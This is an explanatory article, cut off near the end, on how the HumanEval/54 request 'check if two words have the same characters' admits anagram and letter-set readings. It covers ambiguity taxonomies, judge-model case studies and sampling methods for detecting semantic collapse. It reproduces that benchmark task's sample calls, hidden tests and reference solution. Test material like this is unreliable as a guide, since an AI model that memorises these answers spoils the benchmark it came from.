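# Ambiguous coding requests: what "check if two words have the same characters" means, and how language models settle it

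## The request and its possible readings

"Check if two words have the same characters" is a programming task of eight words, and at least two different programs carry it out. The sentence comes from HumanEval, a collection of test problems that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2021 to measure how well language models write code. One program that fits the sentence is an anagram checker. Another tests only whether the two words use the same letters, however often each letter occurs. In the programming language Python, either takes a single line of logic:

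```python
def same_chars(s0, s1):
    return sorted(s0) == sorted(s1)    # anagram reading

def same_chars(s0, s1):
    return set(s0) == set(s1)          # letter-set reading
```

Here `s0` and `s1` are the two words, and `==` gives True if its two sides are equal and False otherwise. `sorted` puts the letters of a word in alphabetical order, so "loop" and "pool" both become l, o, o, p and the first function returns True. `set` collects the distinct letters of a word, so "loop" and "plop" both become {l, o, p} and the second function returns True. The first function returns False for "loop" and "plop" because "loop" has two o's and "plop" has two p's.

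A reading of a request is one specific behaviour that its wording allows. Under the anagram reading, two words match if every letter occurs equally often in both. Under the letter-set reading, they match if they use the same distinct letters. In mathematical terms, the anagram reading compares multisets and the letter-set reading compares sets. A set is defined only by which items it contains, while a multiset also includes how many times each item occurs. As a multiset, "loop" is one l, two o's and one p. Sorting the letters of each word is a convenient way to compare their multisets.

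If n(c, w) is the number of times the letter c occurs in the word w, the anagram reading requires n(c, s0) = n(c, s1) for every letter c. The letter-set reading requires only that n(c, s0) is above zero exactly when n(c, s1) is. Equal counts are either both zero or both above zero, so every anagram pair also has the same letter set. But words with the same letter set need not be anagrams, as "loop" and "plop" show. Functions that implement the two readings therefore disagree only when the words use the same letters but at least one letter occurs more often in one word than in the other. Testing a function on "cat", "act" and "dog" will not show which reading it implements, because none of those words repeats a letter. The letter-set function gives false matches to someone who wanted anagrams, and the anagram function misses real matches for someone who wanted letter sets.

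### The task in HumanEval

HumanEval is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare systems, with 164 programming problems. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe each problem as a function header, a docstring, a working solution and several unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output), with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. They wrote the problems by hand because they had trained their models on a large part of GitHub, the public code-sharing site, which already contained solutions to many known exercises. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OpenAI HumanEval*, the problems are now on GitHub too and will probably appear in later training data, so a newer model may have memorized this task.

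A docstring is the plain-language description at the head of a function. Programmers write it for other programmers, and HumanEval uses it as the request to the model. The task with our sentence has the number HumanEval/54, and its reference solution, in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, is the letter-set function. Below the sentence, the docstring has six sample calls, each with two strings of letters and the expected answer. MacPaw, a software company, lists all six in a translation of the task into the programming language Swift:

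| First word | Second word | Expected | Letter-set function | Anagram function | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eabcdzzzz | dddzzzzzzzddeddabc | True | True | False | same letters, but one d against seven |
| abcd | dddddddabc | True | True | False | same letters, but one d against seven |
| dddddddabc | abcd | True | True | False | the previous pair in reverse order |
| eabcd | dddddddabc | False | False | False | e only in the first word |
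| abcd | dddddddabce | False | False | False | e only in the second word |
| eabcdzzzz | dddzzzzzzzddddabc | False | False | False | e only in the first word |

The anagram function returns False for all six calls, because none of the pairs are anagrams, so it fails exactly the three calls whose expected answer is True. The examples therefore resolve whether counts matter, which the sentence alone leaves ambiguous. Both of our readings give False on the other three calls, but those calls rule out other readings. "Have the same characters" can't just mean that the words share some letters, because "eabcd" and "dddddddabc" share four and the expected answer is False. The same call rules out the reading that the first word need only contain every letter of the second, and the fifth call rules out the converse.

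HumanEval scores a program on tests that the model does not see when it writes the program. MacPaw's version has seven tests for this task. Five repeat sample calls, one changes a final e to an f, and the last pairs "aabb" with "aaccc", which is False on both readings. The anagram function passes four of the seven but gets no credit, because a solution counts only if it passes every test for its problem, as *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* (2024) explains.

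The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks on which a single generated program passes all hidden tests. Researchers estimate it from several programs per task. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give the general formula for n programs of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the formula gives the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen programs is correct. For k = 1 it reduces to c/n. If a model writes ten programs for HumanEval/54, seven that correctly compare letter sets and three that correctly check for anagrams, its pass@1 on the task is 0.7. The three anagram checkers fail only because they follow a different reading of the request, but three programming errors would give the same score.

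### Smaller open points

The sample calls use only lower-case letters, so they don't show how to treat capitals. The docstring of HumanEval/16, a neighbouring task that asks for the number of distinct characters in a string, includes the words "regardless of case". HumanEval/54 has no such phrase, and both functions above treat "A" and "a" as different characters. The tests for a teaching exercise in *CMU Coding Bootcamp*, on the code-hosting site Tangled, are also case-sensitive, so "NNN" and "n" do not match. In the same tests, two empty strings match, but an empty string does not match "a". Both one-line functions give these results, though a programmer might reasonably prefer an error message when there is no word to check.

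Both functions return False for "dormitory" and "dirty room", which puzzle books count as anagrams, because a space is a character too. Accented letters can also cause a mismatch. Contributors to Rosetta Code's *Talk:Determine if a string has all the same characters*, a discussion page on a wiki of programming tasks, point out that a computer can store "ñ" either as one character or as an n followed by a combining tilde. Python treats the second form as two characters by default, so two words that look identical on the screen can fail both tests.

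Whoever writes the program must decide whether capitals, spaces and accents matter, and whether each character must appear the same number of times in both words. These four yes-or-no choices allow sixteen different programs for one request. Few users would care about all sixteen, but the choice about counts stands out because it changes the answer for ordinary lower-case words.

### When a request counts as ambiguous

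Two programs can differ in their code and still implement one reading. A function that counts each letter and compares the counts looks nothing like one that sorts, but it gives the same answers. Yang and colleagues therefore define ambiguity by behaviour. Let 𝕀(R) be the set of all plausible interpretations of a request R, and F_I(x) the output that interpretation I prescribes for input x. Then R is ambiguous for code generation only when

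∃ I, I′ ∈ 𝕀(R) and an input x such that F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x).

A request is ambiguous if it has two plausible readings whose outputs differ on at least one input. For this request, the pair "abcd" and "dddddddabc" is such an input. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition that calls a specification ambiguous if it has several plausible semantic interpretations. The difference is small in practice because the paper also groups programs by their outputs.

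The main difficulty is deciding which readings are plausible, and no formula settles that. "Have the same characters" could mean that the two words are identical, but someone who wanted to check that would more likely ask whether the words are the same. The letter-set reading is easier to defend. In an exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Finger Exercises Lecture 8* (2022), a function named `same_chars` checks whether each character of one string occurs in the other and vice versa, so "abccc" and "caaab" match. The anagram reading needs little defence, because a person who compares the letters of two words usually has anagrams in mind.

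Researchers have in effect classified this sentence in opposite ways. Jia and colleagues give HumanEval/54 as their example of a phrase with two meanings. Yang and colleagues built Orchid, a benchmark of ambiguous requests, by rewriting requirements they took to be clear. Their sources include all 164 HumanEval tasks, and they removed the sample calls before rewriting them. This procedure implies that they treated the sentence as clear even without its examples, although it meets their own definition of an ambiguous requirement.

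Ambiguity also differs from incompleteness and contradiction. A request is incomplete, or underspecified, if it leaves out a detail the programmer needs to determine what the program should do. For example, "Compare two words" does not say which relation to test. A request is contradictory if no program can satisfy all of it, as when someone asks for an anagram checker but adds a sample call in which "abcd" and "dddddddabc" should match. Yang and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark, HumanEvalComm, treats ambiguity, inconsistency and incompleteness as separate categories. Ambiguity and incompleteness are hard to separate, though, because a missing detail is one of the most common reasons a request has several readings.

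### Types of ambiguity, and where this phrase belongs

Yang and colleagues adopt four types from research on software requirements and illustrate each with an altered HumanEval task.

- **Lexical ambiguity** arises from a single word with several meanings. In a request to keep the strings that contain a given "pattern", the word may mean a literal piece of text or a search expression with wildcards. With the pattern "a*" and the strings "aaa", "aa", "a" and "b", the literal reading keeps nothing and the other keeps the first three.
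- **Syntactic ambiguity** arises from grammar. In "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the last word may refer to the sorted list or to the original one.
- **Semantic ambiguity** arises from a whole phrase or sentence. A request to "remove duplicate occurrences" from 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 yields 1, 3, 5 if every repeated number has to go, and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 if one copy of each stays.
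- **Vagueness** arises from a missing detail. "Return the product of the digits" does not specify which digits: for 3526 the answer is 180 with all of them and 15 with only the odd ones.

The syntactic example has a flaw that shows why the definition requires different outputs. The code for its second reading passes the list through a Python set. Standard Python returns the items in a set of small whole numbers in ascending order, so both programs would return the same sorted list for the input Yang and colleagues chose.

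"Have the same characters" fits three of the four types. It could be lexically ambiguous because "characters" can mean kinds of letter or individual occurrences. "Mississippi" has four letters in the first sense and eleven in the second. It could be semantically ambiguous because "same" and "characters" become unclear only when combined in a comparison. The phrase also closely resembles "remove duplicate occurrences", where the doubt also concerns repeats, and Jia and colleagues' label for it, an ambiguous phrase, supports the same classification. It could equally well be vague, since the sentence omits whether counts matter and a few extra words supply that detail, as in Jia and colleagues' rewording. Syntactic ambiguity is hard to defend because both readings parse the sentence the same way.

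A finer list of ten types comes from Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, a benchmark of coding tasks that call for a question to the user. They sort ambiguities by what the programmer still needs to know:

| Type | What is unclear | Counterpart in "same characters" |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | the meaning of a term, action or state | kinds of letter or occurrences |
| Behavior | the required function, objective or side effect | which relation to test |
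| Edge cases | the treatment of boundary or exceptional inputs | empty strings |
| Indices and ranges | where counting starts, whether endpoints belong | none |
| Ordering and atomicity | whether steps happen in turn or at once | none |
| Output format | the structure or layout of the result | True/False or a printed "yes"/"no" |
| Comparison rules | the key for comparing items, the handling of ties | sorted letters or distinct letters |
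| Units | the unit or scale of a quantity | none |
| Collection semantics | what belongs to a collection and how it changes | word as set or as multiset |
| Numerical precision | rounding and tolerance | none |

The choice between anagram and letter set could fall under four of the ten categories: terminology, behavior, comparison rules and collection semantics. "Comparison rules" probably fits best, since the two functions differ in the key they use to compare words. "Behavior" is so broad that almost any ambiguity would qualify.

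Two careful people could therefore classify the phrase differently while agreeing on which readings it allows. One might label it by the wording that causes the ambiguity, and the other by the detail that would resolve it. The published labels do little to settle such cases, because the researchers already knew what had made each request ambiguous. Yang and colleagues chose the type first and had a language model write an ambiguity to match. Fang and colleagues deleted information from complete tasks and assigned types afterwards. Two doctoral students made those deletions and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Someone who reads "the same characters" in an ordinary request has to work out the cause of the ambiguity from the words.

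## How programmers and language models read the phrase

Programmers have published exercises in almost these words for both readings. On Code Golf, a site where people compete to solve tasks in the fewest characters, a challenge asks whether two strings "both have exactly the same characters in them". Kjellerstrand's *Determine whether strings are anagrams* reproduces the challenge above his solution, and the site's edit history, *Timeline for Determine whether strings are anagrams* (2011), dates the early answers to March 2011. The word "anagrams" appears only in the title, but the test cases show that the number of each letter matters. Three of the eight pair words that have the same letters in different numbers ("a" and "aa", "zzz" and "zzzzzzzz", "sleepy" and "pyels"), and the expected answer for all three is false. Kjellerstrand's solution sorts both words and compares them, as the anagram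 function does.

Challenge 233 of the Perl Weekly Challenge, a series of small tasks for users of the programming language Perl, uses the opposite reading. It defines two words as similar if they "consist of the same characters", and its first example counts "aba" and "aabb" as a similar pair. laurent_r (2023), in *Perl Weekly Challenge 233*, solves it by deleting repeated letters from each word and sorting the rest, so that both words become "ab". The definition is not original to the Perl series, since LeetCode's *Count Pairs of Similar Strings*, a practice problem for programmers, has the same definition and the same five words in its first example. The two tasks are therefore one use of the phrase.

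Some writers specify what to ignore, which is more informative than the phrase itself. The course exercise on Tangled is to check whether two strings have the same characters "regardless of order or count", and its tests match "aaaaabbbbbbccccc" with "abc". Tutorialspoint's *Count Pairs Of Similar Strings*, a retelling of the LeetCode problem, adds "regardless of frequency or order" to the definition, presumably because someone expected readers to misread it. By contrast, miguelfermin (2016), a GitHub user, describes a function that ignores only order. It returns false if the strings differ in length, which rules out the letter-set reading, since "abcd" and "dddddddabc" have the same letters but different lengths. A writer who mentions order but not count probably wants counts to matter.

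Function names are a less reliable guide to whether repeated letters count. miguelfermin's function is called `sameCharacters`, and mueschm (2012), another GitHub user, wrote `hasSameCharacters`, which also rejects strings of unequal length. The function on Tangled is called `sameChars`, and the functions in HumanEval and the MIT exercise are both called `same_chars`. Those three compare sets of letters and ignore repeats, which a reader couldn't tell from the abbreviation "chars".

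Even definitions of "anagram" contain the phrase. CodePath's *Valid Anagram*, a guide to an interview exercise, defines anagrams as strings that contain the same characters in a different arrangement. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, explains permutations in the same way, as does a task from the practice site GeeksforGeeks reproduced in *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025), a study of automatic grading. On its own, "contains the same characters" would also cover "loop" and "plop". These definitions exclude that pair only because they also say that the characters are rearranged, and rearranging a word can't add or remove a letter. The request "check if two words have the same characters" doesn't mention rearranging.

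The examples given with the definitions don't show whether letter counts matter. GeeksforGeeks gives "geeks" and "kseeg" as a match and "allergy" and "allergic" as a mismatch, and both functions from the previous section would return the same results, though its explanation of the match does mention frequency. CodePath's lesson on anagrams uses letter-set wording, explaining that "rat" and "car" fail because they do not contain the same "set of characters". Programming Praxis' *Identifying Anagrams* (2015) defines anagrams more carefully, requiring the same letters "with the same number of occurrences".

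Competent people use the phrase both ways in these exercises, and most of them add an example or a qualification that makes clear which meaning they intend. There are too few exercises to establish which reading is more common among programmers.

### How a reader chooses

Someone who has only the sentence must infer what the writer meant from the words, the situation and the writer's likely aims. Linguists call this pragmatic inference. The literal sense of "the same" is not enough here, because whether amounts matter depends on why someone is making the comparison. Two recipes have the same ingredients even if one takes twice as much flour, but two purses do not have the same coins if one holds an extra euro.

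The right check depends on how the letters will be used. Someone who has spelled a word with letter tiles and wants to know whether the same tiles will spell another word, using all of them, needs an anagram check. A sign painter with stencils only needs to compare which letters appear in each word, because one stencil can produce any number of copies. If the request mentioned word games or stencils, few readers would hesitate over which check was meant.

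Without such a sentence, many programmers will think of checking for anagrams, a standard beginner's exercise. Someone who learned that anagrams "contain the same characters" can easily assume the reverse, that words containing the same characters are anagrams. This is a reasonable guess about what people usually want, but it doesn't follow logically, because two words with the same set of letters need not be anagrams.

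The philosopher Paul Grice held that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. His principle supports both readings of this request. A writer who wanted an anagram check could have used the shorter, clearer word "anagram", so "same characters" suggests something else. But a writer who wanted repeated letters ignored should have expected the anagram reading and warned against it, as the exercise on Tangled does. The function name `same_chars` is slight evidence for the letter-set reading, since `is_anagram` would have been the obvious name for an anagram checker, but the examples from miguelfermin and mueschm show how weak that evidence is. When nothing else is known, the anagram reading is probably still the better guess about the writer's purpose, because more people have a use for it.

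### One model, both readings

A language model produces both readings of this sentence in a case study from *MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which studies how well models judge whether a program is correct without running it. The model is DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B-Instruct, a coding model with 16 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The problem statement is "Check if two words have the same characters", with no sample calls shown, and the program to judge is the anagram function, `sorted(s0) == sorted(s1)`. The benchmark labels this program False, meaning incorrect.

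When prompted directly, the model answered True. It described the code as an efficient check for anagrams and called the approach concise and effective. It did not mention that the sentence could mean something else.

Wang and colleagues then had the same model judge the code with their longer procedure, which divides the judgment into smaller checks, such as whether the logic is sound or the requirements are met. For each check the model writes an analysis, and a separate prompt turns the analysis into a yes or a no. A method called Monte Carlo tree search decides which checks to run and in what order. It tries many sequences and returns more often to those that have scored well, ranking a possible next step s mainly by

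UCT(s) = Q(s)/N(s) + α √(ln N_parent(s) / N(s))

where Q(s) is the total reward the step has earned so far, N(s) the number of times the search has visited it, and N_parent(s) the number of visits to the step before it. The left-hand term favours steps with a high average reward, and the right-hand term favours steps the search has rarely tried. Wang and colleagues set the constant α to 3 and ran eight rounds of search per program.

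In the case study, the sequence that the procedure selected has eight steps:

| Step | The analysis in brief | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorting works for anagrams, but may not fit if only distinct characters matter | True |
| 2 | The "formal requirement" is the same unique characters, so the code fails | False |
| 3 | The specification calls for comparing sets of characters | False |
| 4 | Correct as an anagram check, but short of the stated requirement | True |
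| 5 | The code also compares counts, which the problem does not require | False |
| 6 | The code should ignore frequency and does not | False |
| 7 | Sets are faster and more suitable; sorting is valid for anagrams | True |
| 8 | The problem is about sets, and sorting also measures frequency | False |

The vote is five to three for False, which agrees with the benchmark. The same objection appears in all eight analyses, including the three counted as True. In step 4, the conclusion is that the code "falls short" of the requirement, yet the step was counted as True. The three True votes may therefore come from how each analysis was converted into a yes or no, rather than from a preference for anagrams.

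Step 2 is the most puzzling because it quotes a "formal requirement" that the words have the same unique characters, "ignoring frequency and order", but the displayed problem statement contains no such requirement. The model may have inferred it from material that the case study does not show. Wang and colleagues' prompt templates have places for an example and a reference solution, and the template for checking the code's logic includes an instruction to consult both. The requirement is a fair summary of the benchmark's own solution, `set(s0) == set(s1)`, so the model may have inferred it from that code if the prompt included it. Wang and colleagues also tested their procedure without reference solutions, and the case study does not show whether the model had the reference solution or the sample calls.

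The model may also have memorized the task or invented the wording. Approving the anagram function was a plain mistake if the model had seen "abcd" and "dddddddabc" marked True, but if it saw only the sentence, it chose a defensible reading that the benchmark marked wrong. The published template for the direct prompt doesn't settle whether the model saw the example. It has the same places for an example and a reference solution, but it also tells the model to answer only Yes or No. The answer in the case study is an explanation that ends in "True", so the actual prompt may have been different.

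The five False votes are also weaker evidence than five separate opinions. In Wang and colleagues' formal description, the model receives the results of earlier steps when it produces the next one. In step 2 it wrote down a requirement about unique characters, and in steps 4 to 8 it treated that requirement as settled. If the model had no examples and no reference solution, the extra steps let it process the sentence further but gave it no new information about what the writer wanted.

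The scoring also depends on how another model reads the phrase. Before the search starts, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes test cases from the problem statement. At the end of each sequence, the judging model works through the code by hand on three of these tests, seven times each, and the sequence earns a reward if its verdict matches the outcome. When the problem statement is ambiguous, GPT-4o has to pick a reading to fill in the expected outputs. If it expects "loop" and "plop" to match, the anagram function fails and a verdict of False earns the reward. If it expects them not to match, or writes no test with unequal counts, the same function passes. The case study doesn't include the tests, so readers can't tell how much of the final verdict came from GPT-4o's choice.

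In this case, the same model described the code as a good anagram check in one answer and rejected it for comparing counts in another, so a single confident answer is poor evidence that a model has only one reading available. The case does not show how often the model would give each answer, because it contains one direct answer and one selected sequence, chosen to illustrate the procedure's advantages. On the Python tasks of HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in five programming languages, the procedure raised this model's accuracy as a judge from 73.5% to 80.3%, so it still got about one program in five wrong. The model also dates from 2024, so its answers are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would read the sentence. They are also weak evidence of how a model would read it when writing code, because a judge sees a finished program, and one that sorts both words already suggests anagrams.

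### People and models on ambiguous tasks

The case study doesn't compare the model with human readers. An older paper, *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), compares people and models on tasks much simpler than programming. It introduces AmbiBench, a set of six tasks in which a person or a model labels sentences X or Y. Every sentence has two features that could determine the label. For instance, "The hawk is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location.

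Suppose this sentence has the label X and "The director is in the museum" has the label Y. X could then stand for either animals or outdoor places. "The hiker is in the meadow" distinguishes the two rules, because its label is Y if the rule concerns animals and X if it concerns places. The pair "loop" and "plop" distinguishes two readings of "the same characters" in the same way.

In one experiment, Tamkin and colleagues showed people and models two labelled sentences that fitted both rules, then asked them to label a third for which the rules gave different labels. The instruction either named the feature (the informative version) or replaced it with the words "category withheld". Each model received 720 prompts with each type of instruction. The researchers recruited 51 people for one type and 33 for the other, and gave each person a single prompt.

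With the feature withheld, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. But when the intended feature was negation (whether the sentence contained a "not"), people were right every time. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially noticeable to people and was not to the models. A programmer relies on roughly this kind of shared habit when a colleague says "same characters" and both think of anagrams, but it helps only when the speaker has the usual meaning in mind. The negation sentences also varied in whether they named a specific person, and someone who always followed the "not" would have been wrong whenever the name was the intended feature. The sample was also small, with 51 people spread over six tasks, or eight or nine per task.

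When the instruction named the feature, people made no errors on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did almost as well. Both had been trained on human feedback, meaning examples and ratings from people. The other models did poorly, including large ones without such training and smaller ones with it. Even a clear instruction was often not enough to show the models of 2022 which rule to follow.

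A further experiment withheld the feature throughout and supplied up to twenty examples, one after another, with the correct label after each guess. Because Tamkin and colleagues chose the two features of each sentence independently and at random, every example after the first had a one-in-two chance of ruling out the wrong feature. The chance that both features still fit after n examples is therefore

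(1/2)^(n − 1)

which is one half after two examples and about 6% after five. An ideal learner would soon have been almost always right. The 96 participants, sixteen for each feature, fell well short of that, and so did every model. The best of them, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people, who performed about as well as two models without feedback training. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman, since their participants were one sample of online workers and may have grown tired or distracted over twenty sentences.

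These results concern how well people and models use evidence about an ambiguous task. They are more relevant to HumanEval/54, which includes sample calls, than to the sentence about two words alone, which provides hardly any evidence. The comparison with HumanEval/54 is still loose, because each AmbiBench task has exactly two candidate rules, its sentences come from templates, and its participants were not chosen for programming skill.

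Tamkin and colleagues also tested a case closer to ordinary coding. They asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create storage space on Amazon's cloud service, and gave it two examples in which the users had Japanese names and the data centre was in Japan. When the next user had a different kind of name, the model sometimes changed the location, although nothing in the request linked names to locations. It did this far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After a third example, which gave a user from one of these groups the Japanese location, the model was almost always right for other names from that group. A user could easily miss the unwanted change in a long command.

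Asking these models what rule they were following was not a reliable way to find out. After twenty labelled sentences, Tamkin and colleagues asked the two best models to name the withheld category, collecting ten answers per task for each prompt format. The models had been labelling the sentences well, but they only sometimes named religious leaders or proper nouns correctly and did poorly on the other four categories. A model of that generation could follow one reading consistently and still describe it wrongly, so its labels were better evidence of the reading than its explanation.

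## Finding out which reading a model takes

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce an anagram checker on one run and a function that compares sets of letters on the next. To learn how a model usually interprets "check if two words have the same characters", someone has to send it the request several times and compare the programs.

Programs have to be compared by their behaviour. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tests two ways of grouping equivalent programs written by a model. The first uses a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. It put so many programs in the same group that the resulting scores were hardly better than chance at separating correct from incorrect code. The second groups programs by what they do, and it revealed many more differences, especially in Python and the database language SQL.

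### Running and grouping the programs

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a procedure that samples K programs from the model for one request and runs them all on the same list of inputs. Each program's results, listed in order, are its execution signature. A crash counts as a result and is labelled with the type of error. Programs with identical signatures form a semantic cluster, and a cluster's share is its number of programs divided by K.

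Take the ten programs from the pass@1 example, seven that compare letter sets and three that check for anagrams. The 7-to-3 split is invented, not a measurement. Four inputs give these signatures:

| Input | Seven letter-set functions | Three anagram functions |
|---|---|---|
| "cat", "act" | True | True |
| "cat", "dog" | False | False |
| "loop", "pool" | True | True |
| "loop", "plop" | True | False |

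The signatures differ in the last row, so the programs form two clusters, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. Without that row, all ten would fall into one cluster. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) points out that no general method can decide whether two programs agree on every possible input, so any finite list of inputs gives only an approximation.

Semantic entropy condenses the shares into one number. If pᵢ is the share of cluster i,

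H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For the invented split, H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits. A single cluster gives 0 bits, and an even split between two clusters gives 1 bit. In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David (2025) took the measure from earlier work on ordinary text and adapted it to code. They compare programs by symbolic execution, which follows the possible paths through a program with symbols in place of actual values.

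Clusters do not always correspond to readings. A program that has a bug or settles some smaller question differently usually forms a cluster of its own. If one of the three anagram functions converted both words to lower case first, and the inputs included "Cat" and "act", the split would become 7, 2 and 1 and the entropy would rise to 1.16 bits, even though the programs would treat repeated letters as before. Someone still has to look at a program from each cluster to see what the disagreement is about. ClarifyGPT, a system that asks users about unclear requests, skips this step when it flags a request. Jia and colleagues explain that it treats any entropy above zero as a sign of ambiguity.

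Other researchers treat disagreement as a sign of error. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two of its programs, drawn independently, give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. If two programs disagree, at least one must differ from the correct program. It follows that

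incoherence ≤ 2 × error

where the error is the probability that one program gives a wrong output on a random input. On the pair "loop" and "plop", two programs from the invented model disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The error is 0.3 if the user wants letter sets and 0.7 if the user wants anagrams, and the inequality holds in both cases.

The incoherence is 0.42 whichever program the user wants, so it can't show which reading is right. The argument also requires each task to have one correct program. An ambiguous request has one only after someone has settled what the user meant.

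### How little agreement proves

Disagreement among a model's programs is much stronger evidence than agreement. Valentin and colleagues tested sixteen models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems from Google, with ten programs per task and about a thousand inputs. Among the tasks where a model made errors, its programs disagreed on 66% in HumanEval and 69% in MBPP. On the remaining third, the programs agreed on their outputs, at least some of which were wrong.

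Ten sampled programs can all agree even when the model sometimes takes other readings. If those other readings have a total probability of q, the probability that k independent samples include none of them is (1 − q)^k. A reading that the model takes one time in ten is therefore absent from ten samples with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.

To choose the number of samples, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, turn this calculation round, following a theorem of Valentin and colleagues. If someone wants to conclude from k agreeing programs that q is at most ε, and accepts a risk δ of being wrong, the required number is

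k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With δ = 0.05, which corresponds to 95% confidence, and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 299, or roughly 300. Here is what different numbers of agreeing samples can establish, with Richter and Papadakis's estimates of the price of running 378 MBPP tasks on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Programs per task | Other readings may still have a joint probability of | Chance of missing a reading with probability 0.1 | Cost |
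|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% | $6.52 |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | $13.04 |
| 25 | 11% | 7% | $32.60 |
| 300 | 1% | almost none | about $391 |

Researchers moved up this table, toward fewer samples, as models became more expensive. According to Richter and Papadakis, the ClarifyGPT experiments used 25 samples, Valentin and colleagues used ten, and Sharma and David used five.

A model may take a reading only one time in ten. Jia and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a program to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels" in a text. The user wanted to swap the case of every letter and then replace the vowels, but only 10% of the model's programs did this. The other 90% swapped the case of the consonants only. If these shares reflect the model's true probabilities, a test with ten samples would miss the reading the user wanted about one time in three.

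The formula also requires independent samples and inputs on which the readings give different results. Samples aren't independent if a provider reuses stored answers, so Richter and Papadakis spread their requests over separate sessions and access keys. Even if 300 programs agree on "cat", "act" and "dog", those inputs don't test how the programs treat repeated letters.

Even under ideal conditions, the formula limits only what the model is likely to write, not what the user may have meant. Jia and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to remove "repeating" connections from a graph, a network of points joined by lines. The request could mean deleting every connection that occurs more than once, or keeping one copy of each. It came with an example in which all copies had to be deleted. The model wrote twenty programs, all of which kept one copy. Their semantic entropy was zero, but every program failed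 the example.

### Semantic collapse

Richter and Papadakis call it semantic collapse when all sampled programs fall into one cluster even though the request has several readings. Collapse is benign if the shared reading is the intended one and detrimental if it is not. A user who looks only at the programs can't tell which kind has occurred, because the programs agree in both cases.

To measure how often this happens, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, all released in 2025. The tasks came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add more tests to the older HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, and from LiveCodeBench, from which they used 182 competition problems published after January 1, 2025. They used each benchmark in its original wording and in deliberately unclear versions that Papadakis and other colleagues had prepared for earlier studies. MBPP+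 had an ambiguous version, an incomplete one and a contradictory one.

For each task, they drew programs one at a time and stopped as soon as a second cluster appeared, since one program in a different cluster rules out collapse. If ten programs gave the same outputs on all of the benchmark's test inputs, they recorded a collapse. They classed the collapse as detrimental if none of the programs passed the tests.

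Unclear wording made the programs more varied, as earlier researchers had assumed, and raised average incoherence by a factor of 2.79. But on 50% to 73% of the altered MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs still behaved identically. With 25 programs per task, the range was 24% to 62%.

| Benchmark | Detrimental collapse in original wording | Effect of the altered wording |
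|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | over 3% of tasks | 1.07 to 3.67 times the original rate |
| MBPP+ | 10% to 16% | 1.45 to 5.53 times, reaching 23% to 55% |
| LiveCodeBench | 18% to 32% | 0.92 to 1.00 times |

The HumanEval figure is the minimum across models. It matches GPT-4.1-mini's rate of 3.0%, or five of 164 tasks. Qwen3's rate must have been higher. On the altered HumanEval tasks, Qwen3 collapsed in 89.6% of cases and found a correct program in only 69.1%, so it both collapsed and failed on at least a fifth of them. The altered wording multiplied the rate of this combination by at most 3.67, so Qwen3's original rate was above 5%. The upper figure for MBPP is uncertain, because the paper gives 10% to 16% in one place and 10% to 11% in another.

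One of the unaltered tasks, MBPP/294, shows how a collapse happens. The task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text, and the description doesn't explain what "maximum" means for such a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of either kind every time, but the benchmark's tests require the largest whole number. Many programmers would read the task the same way as the model, so "detrimental" means only that the programs differ from what the benchmark's writer intended. By the same standard, a model that wrote ten anagram checkers for the bare sentence from HumanEval/54 would also show detrimental collapse.

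Such cases also occur when the request is clear. LiveCodeBench has the highest rates with its original wording, and making the wording less clear barely changed them. Its problems are hard, and its descriptions include sample inputs and outputs that partly make up for missing words. Models probably fail there mostly because they settle on the same faulty solution rather than because they misread the problem.

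On MBPP, GPT-4.1-mini collapsed on a wrong program in 11% of the original tasks and, in the altered versions, 23% of the ambiguous tasks, 32% of the incomplete ones and 50% of the contradictory ones. Ambiguity therefore roughly doubled the rate, while the largest increase in the table is much greater. The contradictory tasks are the hardest to interpret. No program can satisfy a contradictory request in full, so a model that consistently follows one half of it is marked wrong only because the tests check the other half.

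### More samples and higher temperatures

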